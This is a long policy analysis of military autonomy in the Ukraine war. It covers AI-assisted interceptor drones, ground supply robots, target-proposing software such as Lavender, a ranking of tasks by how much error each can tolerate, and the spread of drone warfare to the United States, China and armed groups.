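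Interceptor drones already do much of Ukraine's air defence. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that their share of the Russian drones destroyed had reached 30 percent by the end of last winter, and was over 70 percent for Shaheds around Kyiv. In June, Syrskyi said that they had destroyed over 3,500 drones in May and now accounted for most of the aerial weapons Ukraine stopped.

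CEPA's *Ukraine's air defenses world class and improving* quotes Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying that interceptors destroyed over 33,000 drones in March, twice as many as in February. This implies about 16,500 in February, or 11 times Syrskyi's figure. Fedorov's count includes drones over the front line, where many targets are small scouting and attack drones, so the two officials were probably measuring different campaigns.

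### Jet-powered drones and the case for more autonomy

Jet-powered drones may push interceptors towards autonomy more than pilot shortages do. The Sting interceptor can reach over 300 kilometres an hour. An ordinary Shahed flies at about 180, so the Sting can approach from behind and close the last kilometre in about 30 seconds. The jet-powered versions fly at around 400 kilometres an hour, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026).

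A Sting interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour can't catch a drone flying at 400 from behind. If it attacks head-on, the two close at 700 kilometres an hour and cover the last kilometre in about five seconds. Against the fastest Russian models, which reach 650 kilometres an hour according to NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), that would fall to less than four seconds. A pilot watching delayed video has almost no chance to correct a mistake in that time.

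Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster drones can cut the time gun crews have to react from about a minute to six seconds.

The effect appears in the combined results for Ukraine's air defences. In October they stopped 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of jet-powered ones, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Russia launched 6,473 drones of both kinds and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, so about 60 percent of the drones must have been jet-powered. During one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered drones and neutralised 91 percent of the others, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

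Faster interceptors and better software can both help, but Ukraine still has to make the interceptors cheaply. In early December, Ukrinform reported the first head-on interception of a Geran-5, one of the jet-powered models, by an interceptor with AI. This shows that the manoeuvre is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it works.

### How autonomous interceptors are now

In March 2026 most pilots still flew interceptors by hand. The commander of one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units told Air Force Times, "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working." The commander's biggest need was better radar. Even software that steers perfectly towards a Shahed is little use if the crew doesn't know where to send the interceptor.

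By June there were signs of change. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes an interceptor test by the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. A pilot flew the interceptor by remote control, and its software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have. The pilot flew closer and set the software to follow the target. The software steered the interceptor into range, and the pilot pressed a button to order the final attack.

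SkyFall had trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. The company said its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions overall.

Another Ukrainian company, MaXon, has automated "95 percent" of the interception process, according to Fedorov. That figure is not the interceptor's success rate. An operator still selects the target and authorises the attack, and the interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and homes in. The Defence Ministry said the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region.

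SkyFall is also testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. If they work, one pilot could supervise several interceptions at once. Ukraine needs this because it can build interceptors faster than it can train pilots. SkyFall says it alone can make 50,000 a month.

Remote control also makes better use of pilots. CEPA reports that one pilot shot down two Shaheds from 500 kilometres away. A pilot in Kyiv can therefore switch to whichever region is under attack, which saves time without giving the software any more authority. But this depends on a good link. In February 2026, when SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that Russia was using without permission, some Ukrainian units also lost their connections.

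### Friendly aircraft and people on the ground

Interceptors share the sky over Ukraine with other aircraft. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* that F-16 and Mirage fighters hunt drones alongside them. In an August article, Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst at RUSI, on helicopters and propeller aircraft that do the same job at lower cost.

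A Sting is too slow to catch an F-16 in normal flight, but it can overtake most helicopters. The faster interceptors Ukraine is building to catch jet-powered drones will put more of its own aircraft at risk. The videos of Shaheds used to train the software may also include few friendly helicopters, although a helicopter looks very different from a triangular drone.

Even a low error rate would be unacceptable here. If interceptors came within reach of 20 friendly crewed aircraft a day and mistook one in a thousand for a Russian drone, they would attack a friendly aircraft every 50 days on average. Crews could avoid most of these encounters by keeping interceptors and crewed aircraft in separate areas or at different altitudes, which is easier than making the software perfect.

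Air defences must make far fewer mistakes where the airspace is open to civilian flights. In December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian city of Grozny, and 38 people died when it crashed. A self-launching interceptor that was safe enough for Ukraine's closed airspace might be too dangerous near a busy European airport.

People below are at risk even when the interceptor hits the right target. A Shahed carries a warhead of 50 to 100 kilograms, and an engineer quoted by CEPA estimates that an interceptor probably needs at least a kilogram of explosive to detonate the warhead in the air. If a lighter charge only breaks a wing, the warhead can fall intact and explode on the ground.

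Crews can reduce the danger from falling wreckage by intercepting drones over fields, before they reach a city. A program with a map of populated areas could do this too, but besides recognising the Shahed, it would have to compare the risk to people below with the risk to people at the likely target. A fast drone also leaves little time to wait for a safer place to shoot it down. Official tallies of drones destroyed don't show how many people the wreckage has hurt.

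### Ground robots that carry supplies

Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, doubling about every five months. Specialists verify each mission, so the army can measure its results well. But the total includes only completed missions, so it doesn't show how many robots broke down or were destroyed by Russian drones on the way.

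Operators drove most of these robots by remote control, so the growth isn't evidence of autonomy. The first largely autonomous runs took place this year. In October, the Lava Regiment of the Khartia corps sent a robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). The robot drove 93 percent of the way by itself, and an operator drove it the other 1.4 kilometres.

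Before the robot set off, another system had travelled the route and scanned it with lasers to make a three-dimensional model of the terrain. During the mission, the robot used its cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could adjust the route and set the speed for each part.

A robotaxi that needed a remote driver for 7 percent of every journey would be hard to run as a business, but a military robot that needed as much help could be very useful to an army short of operators. If each robot needed help 7 percent of the time, at random, an operator supervising five of them would face two or more requests at once only about 4 percent of the time. Robots could usually wait for help, though stopping in the open would give Russian drones longer to find them.

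### Why driving is harder than flying

A drone can rise above almost every obstacle, but a ground robot has to deal with craters, mud, wire and fallen trees. Some of these are hard to recognise with a camera, because a shallow puddle can look the same as a flooded crater. A night of rain or shelling can also make a firm road impassable and earlier laser scans of it out of date. In November 2026 a photographer near Kramatorsk took a picture of soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand.

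A supply robot also has to keep making correct decisions for much longer than an FPV drone. Terminal guidance controls the drone for perhaps 20 seconds, while a 20-kilometre supply run can take hours. If the robot's software handled each 100-metre stretch correctly 99.5 percent of the time, it would complete all 200 stretches without a mistake on only 37 percent of runs. Reaching 90 percent would require a success rate of about 99.95 percent per stretch.

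But most of these mistakes do little harm. A stuck robot can wait for its operator, and the army can send another robot with the same ammunition. At worst, the army usually loses the robot, which cost about $17,000 on average in 2025, and its cargo. The alternative is often to send soldiers along a road that Russian drones are watching.

The army can use the same robot for supply runs and evacuations, but a wounded soldier may die if the robot stops or takes a wrong turn. Lava plans to use its system for evacuations next, and it would be sensible to require a much lower failure rate there than on supply runs. The robot should still be compared with the other ways of reaching the soldier, and sometimes there may not be any.

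TENCORE sells a module for ground robots that have lost both their communications link and satellite navigation. The module follows instructions prepared before the mission, so the robot can keep going when jamming would otherwise strand it. In Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), the company's chief executive cites a regimental commander's statistics that the module has already helped to "save more than 30% of the assets".

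The claim is plausible but weakly supported. It comes from the seller, who was repeating a customer's message. TENCORE had delivered just over 20 kits, so 30 percent could mean six or seven robots. It is also unclear whether the module saved 30 percent of all the robots or 30 percent of those that would have been lost.

If the module did prevent 30 percent of losses, each robot would complete about 43 percent more missions before the army lost it. A unit could then pay up to about $7,300 to fit the module to a $17,000 robot without raising the cost per mission. TENCORE plans to deliver 210 kits, which should provide a better test if units also use similar robots without the module for comparison.

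### Long-range strikes on fixed sites

A refinery doesn't move, so the user can choose it, study its surroundings and load its location before launch. The software only has to navigate there and perhaps find a particular tank. If the attack fails, the user can try again the next night.

The user can also afford heavy losses. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* found that Russia often lost more than 75 percent of its drones and kept launching them. If each drone cost $35,000 and a quarter got through, the user would spend $140,000 for each one that arrived. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* therefore evaluates the campaign by the cost per target struck rather than the share of drones that fail.

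The harm from hitting the wrong target depends on what is nearby. A drone that misses a refinery by half a kilometre may land in a field if the refinery is isolated, or hit an apartment building if the refinery is in a city. Satellite images can show a fire at the target but rarely show why other drones never arrived.

Jamming is a strong reason to put onboard guidance in long-range drones, though Russia has found another solution. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes drones that pass a radio signal from one to the next, so that a distant operator can see the target and steer. In an attack on a Kyiv business centre in September, one jet-powered drone circled at almost three kilometres and relayed the signal for the drone that struck the building.

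This weakens the prediction that jamming will force every long-range drone to become autonomous. It also shows that having a person in control doesn't by itself protect civilians, since Russia used the video link over Kyiv to hit civilian infrastructure more accurately.

### Vehicles in the emptied zone near the front

FPV drones are cheap enough to miss often, and crews usually have more to send. Most civilians have left the strip nearest the front, so a vehicle there is much more likely to be military than one on a city street. But it may be carrying the wounded, or belong to the drone's own side or to a resident who stayed.

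During SkyFall's tests, Varenikova saw how easily software can choose a vehicle. A pilot marked points near a dark green minivan as it drove in and out of the trees, and the software moved the aim onto the minivan by itself. This function would help a hurried pilot attack a military truck, but it could also pull a drone onto a family's car.

A cheap drone can take more time to check its target than a soldier who fears attack. In Brookings' article on military AI errors, the defence researcher Larry Lewis argues that autonomous machines can move closer and wait for better evidence, because losing a machine is better than killing the wrong people. A one-way drone with a limited battery can wait only briefly, and it may have to abandon the attack if it still cannot confirm the target.

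Ground robots could make mistaken attacks on vehicles less deadly. If more supply vehicles are driverless, more of the friendly vehicles hit by mistake will have nobody aboard, though some will still carry the wounded. Successful attacks on the enemy's driverless vehicles would also be worth less, since they would kill no crew.

Fibre-optic drones also make self-targeting less urgent at the distances where most of these attacks happen. Vehicles therefore rank below isolated fixed sites, which are usually too far away for a cable.

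### Sea drones

The open sea is almost as uncluttered as the sky, and a warship is a large target with a distinctive shape. Wood and colleagues point out that some anti-ship missiles can already choose a target from a group of vessels. A sea drone has more time than a missile to observe a ship before attacking.

Early in 2024, Ukraine sank the *Ivanovets*, a Russian missile ship worth around $60 million, with Magura V5 sea drones that cost roughly $250,000 each. At those prices, one drone would pay for itself with about a 0.4 percent chance of sinking such a ship. But a navy has far fewer sea drones than an army has FPV drones, so it can't learn from thousands of failures.

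Cargo ships and tankers from neutral countries cross the Black Sea, and mistakenly attacking one could kill its crew, spill oil and damage relations with several governments. Merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, but some turn the signal off or falsify it, so a missing signal doesn't prove that a ship is hostile. Ports are much more cluttered than open water, with warships lying beside tugs and ferries.

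Operators can usually steer sea drones by satellite, and a one-second delay matters less than it does for an interceptor because sea drones are slower. Autonomy is therefore most useful as a backup when the link is lost. Sea drones rank below land vehicles because each wrong strike could do so much harm and a person can usually do the job.

### Software that proposes targets

Software that proposes targets doesn't fire on them, so a person can catch its mistakes before anyone dies. This should make errors more tolerable, but only if that person has the time and information to find them.

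The best-known example is Israel's Lavender system. Wood and colleagues describe it as essentially a database that ranks people by how likely they are to be a threat, using phone records, social connections and frequent changes of address. Another Israeli system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other objects as targets.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence sources said that officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found errors in about 10 percent. Sources also said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

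If 10 percent of the 37,000 were errors, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. With a sample of 400, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 13 percent. It could also have been higher if the officers relied on the same faulty information as the software. These figures don't measure deaths, because Israel didn't attack everyone on the list and many strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours.

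The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Wood and colleagues note that Israel has also played down Gospel, likening it to a glorified Excel sheet. But even a simple list can lead to wrongful killings if officers treat being on it as sufficient evidence.

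Later reporting raised doubts about the wider targeting process but didn't measure Lavender's error rate. *The New York Times* found in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its limits on civilian deaths and often relied on a crude model to estimate how many civilians were near a target. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's total death toll was about 53,000. The Israeli military disputed the figures. They also cover every kind of attack and leave out fighters whose names Israel didn't know.

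Human approval can be a weak safeguard. Brookings describes how an American Patriot operator approved the attack on a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 without independently checking the system's advice. Military analysts have more time than a Patriot crew, but pressure to work through a long list of proposed targets can remove that advantage.

### Where tolerance is low

Recognising a soldier is easier than recognising what that soldier is doing. In SkyFall's tests, team members pretended to be Russian soldiers, and the software locked onto one of them and waited for the pilot's order. But a person crawling in an image could be attacking, hiding or dying. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. This was possible because operators could see that the soldiers wanted to surrender.

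In cities, wrong strikes do serious harm, and many people and objects resemble targets. Drones can also kill civilians without misidentifying them, as one did when it killed three at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. An army that accepts such deaths may still use unreliable software in cities, but better results against tanks in open fields don't show that the software will be safe on a street.

Crewed aircraft are few, expensive and fast, and a friendly one can look like an enemy on radar. The Royal Air Force suffered its first losses of the 2003 Iraq war when an American Patriot battery mistook a Tornado jet for a missile aimed at the battery's radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had failed, and the battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Any one of these faults alone might have been harmless.

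Nuclear warning tolerates unreliable AI the least. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the software has no real examples to learn from, and every alarm so far has been false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. A country would have only minutes to correct an error before retaliating, and it couldn't recall its missiles after launch. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

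### Older weapons and the limits of the ranking

Navies accepted automated weapons long before modern AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect and shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor's order. It protects a small area around a ship, where the crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile.

The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, has a record of both failing to fire and firing at the wrong target. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was on standby. In 1991 another ship's Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse missiles, and some of the rounds hit the battleship *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Navies kept the gun despite these failures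 because people react too slowly to do its job.

Sea mines fit the ranking less well. A simple contact mine can't distinguish a warship from a ferry, can't cancel an attack and may remain dangerous for years. Navies tried to limit the harm by keeping mines in known areas and warning other ships. They also developed more selective mines, such as the American CAPTOR, which detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo, but many countries still used indiscriminate ones.

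Landmines have the same problem on land. The *Landmine Monitor* counted 5,757 casualties from mines and explosive remnants in 2023, and civilians made up 84 percent of those whose status was known. Five countries bordering Russia have since left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, evidently judging the risk of killing their own citizens to be smaller than the risk of invasion.

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command. Its government feared that an American attack would kill everyone who could order a response. If the Perimeter system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, it could give officers in a bunker the authority to launch. People still had a role, but the system shows that leaders may automate even the last task on the list when they think the alternative is having no response.

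These cases show that the ranking doesn't limit what armies will accept. Fear of defeat can raise the tolerable error rate in any task. So can indifference to the victims, which may help explain why an army would tolerate a 10 percent error rate in a list of people to kill. Armies that don't count their mistakes may also keep using a weapon they would abandon if they knew the results.

The ranking is therefore most useful for armies that suffer real consequences from wrong strikes and have other ways to fight.

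| Rank | Task | Main reasons | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intercepting attack drones | The sky is clear and interceptors are cheap, but friendly aircraft need protection | People authorise attacks; Ukraine has AI-assisted kills, and automatic launch is in testing |
| 2 | Long-range strikes on isolated fixed sites | The target is known and stays in place, but a stray drone can kill people nearby | Onboard navigation is in use; people choose the sites |
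| 3 | Carrying supplies by ground robot | Errors rarely kill anyone, but the terrain is difficult | Remote control dominates; mostly autonomous runs have begun |
| 4 | Attacking vehicles in the emptied zone near the front | Misses are cheap, but friendly and civilian vehicles may be present | People usually choose the target; terminal guidance is spreading |
| 5 | Attacking warships with sea drones | Ships are easy to see, but an attack on a neutral one could be disastrous | People steer most sea drones remotely |
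| 6 | Proposing targets | People can check the proposals, but may approve them too quickly | Israel has used such systems in war |
| 7 | Attacking individual soldiers | Software can't reliably recognise sides, surrender or wounds | Companies are testing software that locks onto people |
| 8 | Attacking targets in cities | Many civilians are close to any target | Russia has tested self-targeting drones in a city |
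| 9 | Attacking crewed aircraft | One mistake can kill a friendly crew or an airliner full of people | US Patriot crews must engage aircraft manually |
| 10 | Nuclear warning and command | There is no second try, and a mistake could kill millions | People keep the launch decision |

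## How the weapons spread to other states and armed groups

Attack drones are spreading quickly, but the ability to use them by the million is not. By late August 2026 the United States had received 13,440 small attack drones from the first round of its main purchasing programme. Ukraine would build that many in about 17 hours at a rate of 7 million a year. Islamic State and Mexican cartels have used drones for years, but there is little evidence of autonomy in their attacks.

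### What copies easily and what does not

Civilian factories already make the frames, motors, cameras and small computers that attack drones need, and much of the software is free. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) gives several examples of military reuse. Ukrainian companies run attack drones on open-source flight software. The US military has its own version of ROS, a free software toolkit originally meant for civilian robots. Islamic State began using shop-bought drones and open-source software almost a decade ago.

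Righetti and Boulanin think any motivated person or group could build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts. That is probably true of a single crude weapon, but they add that even experts can struggle to reuse poorly tested or documented code. This difficulty may lessen, because newer models work across many kinds of robot and need less engineering.

| Element | How easily it spreads | Why |
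|---|---|---|
| Airframes, motors and cameras | Easily | Civilian industry makes them in bulk |
| Small computers | Easily, at least in modest numbers | Resellers supply buyers the maker won't |
| Open-source flight and vision software | Easily, though adapting it takes skill | Anyone can download it |
| Trained targeting models | Easily once a copy leaks | They are files, and a captured drone may contain one |
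| Combat footage | Slowly | Its owners control access, and it goes out of date |
| Trained crews and technicians | Slowly | People need practice and experienced teachers |
| Supply and repair | Slowly | They need workshops, stores and steady money |
| Rapid redesign | Very slowly | Engineers need constant reports from combat |

Rapid redesign may be the hardest thing to copy. An army at peace can buy the same drone as Ukraine, but its engineers can't learn from combat what no longer works.

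Skilled people can carry this knowledge abroad, though only in small numbers. According to CEPA, more than 200 Ukrainian service personnel have gone to the Middle East to help defend allied states against Iranian air attacks. According to *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026), Ukraine has asked Gulf states for money and technology in return for such help and has clamped down on drone exports that bypass government approval.

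### Cost and organisational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Costs are lower if civilian industry already makes the technology. Change is harder for armed forces that define their purpose narrowly, rarely experiment, or have existed long enough for many people to have a stake in the old methods.

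Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise around them, so few navies have adopted them fully. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it is hard to adopt for a group with established methods and supporters who might object. Horowitz found that newer groups took it up while some older ones, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

Ten thousand FPV drones at $400 each cost $4 million, not much more than one Patriot missile. An army has to change far more to use them well than to buy them. Each strike takes several people, and many drones arrive needing repair. The army also has to assign radio frequencies, run workshops near the front and let units replace a supplier whose product has stopped working.

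If Horowitz is right, many states and armed groups will acquire some drones, but only a few will use them on Ukraine's scale. Armies attached to their tank and aircraft branches will probably adopt drones more slowly than their budgets suggest. They may do better to create a new organisation, as Ukraine did when it made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch, than to change an existing one.

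Autonomous guidance reduces the pilot training that drones require, which makes them easier for an organisation to adopt. But somebody has to collect images, retrain the software and test it whenever the enemy or the season changes. An army may therefore need fewer pilots but more engineers, who are also scarce.

### American orders and deliveries

The Pentagon first tried to buy cheap drones in bulk through its Replicator initiative. The initiative aimed to field "multiple thousands" between 2023 and 2025, but Steckler and Winter-Levy report that it delivered only hundreds.

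Its successor, the Drone Dominance Program, buys drones through four competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones and the best performers win orders. Officials want to raise purchases from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in a later one and cut the price per drone from $5,000 to about $3,000, according to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

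The first Gauntlet ended in March 2026. The winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months later, they had delivered 60 percent, as Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*.

| Date | Stage | Drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Planned order for the first phase | 30,000 | Department of War |
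| June 2026 | Ordered | 20,000 | Breaking Defense |
| June 2026 | Shipped | About 2,960 | Breaking Defense |
| June 2026 | Accepted by the military | 1,040 | Breaking Defense |
| August 25, 2026 | Ordered | 22,320 | Roblin |
| August 25, 2026 | Delivered | 13,440 | Roblin |
| September 2026 | Planned purchases after the second Gauntlet | About 60,000 | Harper |
| By 2027 | Goal for all phases | Over 200,000 | Harper |

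Officials kept using the planned figure after orders fell short of it. A Pentagon official said the department had "ordered 30,000", but Breaking Defense found only 20,000 orders listed on the programme's website in June. The 13,440 deliveries include drones that the military had not formally accepted. All the drones from three of the suppliers were still awaiting inspection in August, which could mean faulty parts or slow paperwork.

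Only three of the 11 winning companies had finished their deliveries. Roblin blames a shortage of parts. US law bars the military from using the Chinese components that make Ukrainian and Russian drones cheap, and American and European factories don't yet make enough motors, batteries, sensors and flight electronics to replace them. Officials knew this when they designed the programme and hoped large orders would persuade companies to build more factories.

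The programme may work. Neros, an American company that specialised early in mass production, completed its order of 2,400 drones and received another for 2,000. But the target price of $3,000 is still about eight to ten times that of a Ukrainian FPV drone. Even if the programme reached 200,000 drones, Ukraine would make that many in about ten days.

Performance seems to be improving faster than supply. In the second Gauntlet, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. Harper reports that all 11 models tested over long distances reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. These figures are not quite comparable, because one counts models and the other counts drones, and the models in the second Gauntlet had already come through a qualifying round of 79 systems. A drone that can fly 15 kilometres may also still miss its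 target.

### How autonomous the American drones will be

The Department of War describes the 200,000 drones it wants as "artificial intelligence-enabled". The phrase could cover anything from stabilised flight to autonomous targeting, so the total gives little indication of how many would be autonomous.

High drone prices give the United States more reason to add guidance. A $500 guidance module on a $5,000 drone would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15 to 16.5 percent. On a $400 drone, the same module would have to raise the rate from 15 to about 34 percent. The American stock may therefore be small but contain a higher share of guided drones than Ukraine's.

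Some guided drones are already reaching US units outside the Gauntlets. Perennial Autonomy, a company associated with Eric Schmidt, won a contract worth up to $500 million for several drones, including the Bumblebee, which has steered itself into targets in Ukraine. Roblin reports that Perennial has delivered many drones directly to US units, although the Gauntlet website listed no deliveries from the company.

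Large official totals can also be misleading. In November the Department of War announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 unmanned and counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and only about 1,300, or 5 percent of the total, were one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

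Even 1,300 is a large change for the US military, which announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East only in December 2025 (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). The squadron uses LUCAS, a long-range drone that doesn't need a pilot steering through a headset, so commanders can treat it much like a cheap missile. Adopting LUCAS is a smaller organisational change than giving every infantry squad its own FPV drones.

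### A new command

The United States is now trying to change its military organisation as well as its equipment. The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters and be ready to begin limited work (initial operational capability) by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had until December 4 to tell the services to create career fields for robotics, until December 31 to consult Congress on the command's legal powers, and until January 7 to send the president a nominee for commander.

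The career fields may matter most. An officer who expects promotion for commanding tanks or flying jets has little reason to spend years on expendable drones. A recognised career in robotics would give some people a stake in the new weapons. Horowitz's theory treats this kind of change as difficult.

Establishing a new unified command requires legislation. If Congress doesn't act, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers, but these might not include the authority over budgets and personnel that the command needs. The Army is creating its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under an order of October 1, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. Two new headquarters could speed adoption, or they could spend their first year in disputes over which has authority.

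### Allies and China

Ukrainian designs have moved abroad faster than Ukrainian production methods. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian Defense Drones was among the winners of the first Gauntlet, and that the programme manager told senators Ukrainian companies had committed to manufacture in the United States. Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered 2,000 drones by August, all still awaiting inspection. It already had the design and experience, but now has to build drones without the Chinese parts that Ukrainian factories use.

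Britain and Ukraine agreed in June 2025 to share battlefield technology (Defence Industry Europe, *UK and Ukraine sign defence technology agreement to boost drone production*) for three years (ASDNews, *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK - Ukraine Partnership*, 2025). Steckler and Winter-Levy report that Germany also has a long-term partnership with Ukraine to develop drones and defences against them. These agreements are a poor measure of how many weapons either country has produced. Europe makes about 1.2 to 1.7 million drones a year if Kubilius is right that its output is one-sixth of Ukraine's.

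Interceptors may spread through Europe sooner than attack drones. They tolerate unreliable AI better than any other weapon, and a government can buy them to defend its cities without reorganising its infantry. NATO countries were already shopping for them in spring 2026, and sellers were competing over price differences of thousands of dollars, not millions (Livingstone, 2026, *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything*).

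China could probably build more attack drones than any other country, since its factories supply both sides of the war in Ukraine. It wouldn't face the parts shortage that has delayed the American programme. But the Chinese army has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat footage of its own and few experienced drone crews.

China might obtain some combat experience from Russia. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. If Russia shared footage and instructors on a large scale, China could combine that recent experience with the world's largest drone industry.

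### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine decided in March 2026 to let foreign partners train AI on its combat data. The data includes millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of flights, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. Partners can train models on the images through a Ukrainian platform, but they can't take the images off it.

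This material is valuable because most armies have nothing like it. The United States and Israel have plenty of combat footage, but Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that much of it shows weaker enemies from high above. It contains few examples of tanks dodging small drones at close range. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the Navy keeps only a tiny part of it, so the rest can't be used for training.

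Combat images also go out of date. Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, and CEPA notes that a model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise a modified tank. An archive copied today would be less useful in a year, so partners need continued access to new images, which gives Ukraine a way to keep them interested.

More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to combat data for training AI by June, according to УНН's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*. Foreign access has moved more slowly. In August, Britain and Ukraine signed a declaration on AI that creates no legally binding obligations, according to the UK government (2026). A month later, more than six months after the original decision, Britain invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that works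 without communications or satellite navigation, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

By then the platform held over 5 million labelled frames. To protect its soldiers, Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release, so partners always train on data from slightly earlier in the war.

One of the first British projects uses buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at military bases, and another explores low-power chips for future drones and robots, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. The chips could eventually be very important for onboard guidance, but neither project has given Britain a better attack drone yet.

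Over time, the arrangement should help companies in partner countries build recognition software without their countries having to fight a war first. It gives them access to scarce training images, but the partners must still train crews, organise repairs and learn how to redesign drones quickly. The restrictions protect the images, but a company that trains a model for its own drones presumably keeps the model, and an enemy could recover a copy from a drone that fails to explode. The copy would become less useful as the battlefield changed, but it might still be good enough for an armed group to attack ordinary trucks.

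### Cartels and other armed groups

Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels that rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. If that pace continued for the rest of the year, the annual number doubled about every ten or eleven months after 2021. Some of the early growth may reflect better reporting, since few people were looking for such attacks in 2020.

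The totals are tiny next to those in Ukraine, where crews recorded about 2 million drone strikes in less than 11 months of 2026. But a cartel can frighten a town or drive off local police with a few hundred attacks a year, so an armed group can benefit from drones long before it could supply an army with them.

Cartels may also be seeking training from the war. In July 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was reportedly investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined the International Legion, Ukraine's force of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. Even if the allegation is true, this training can't explain the earlier rise in attacks. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from conflict zones so far.

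They expect this kind of transfer to make catastrophic terrorist attacks more likely to succeed, but not more frequent. They have moderate confidence in this and estimate only the direction of the change, not its size. They also assume that armed groups will gain access to capable AI, without predicting when. Most drone attacks are far less destructive than catastrophic terrorism, so their conclusion is at best indirect evidence about self-targeting drones.

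### Whether software can replace an organisation

A group that wants to terrorise civilians has no reason to wait for accurate software. If the software replaced trained pilots, a small group could launch attacks that once required an army.

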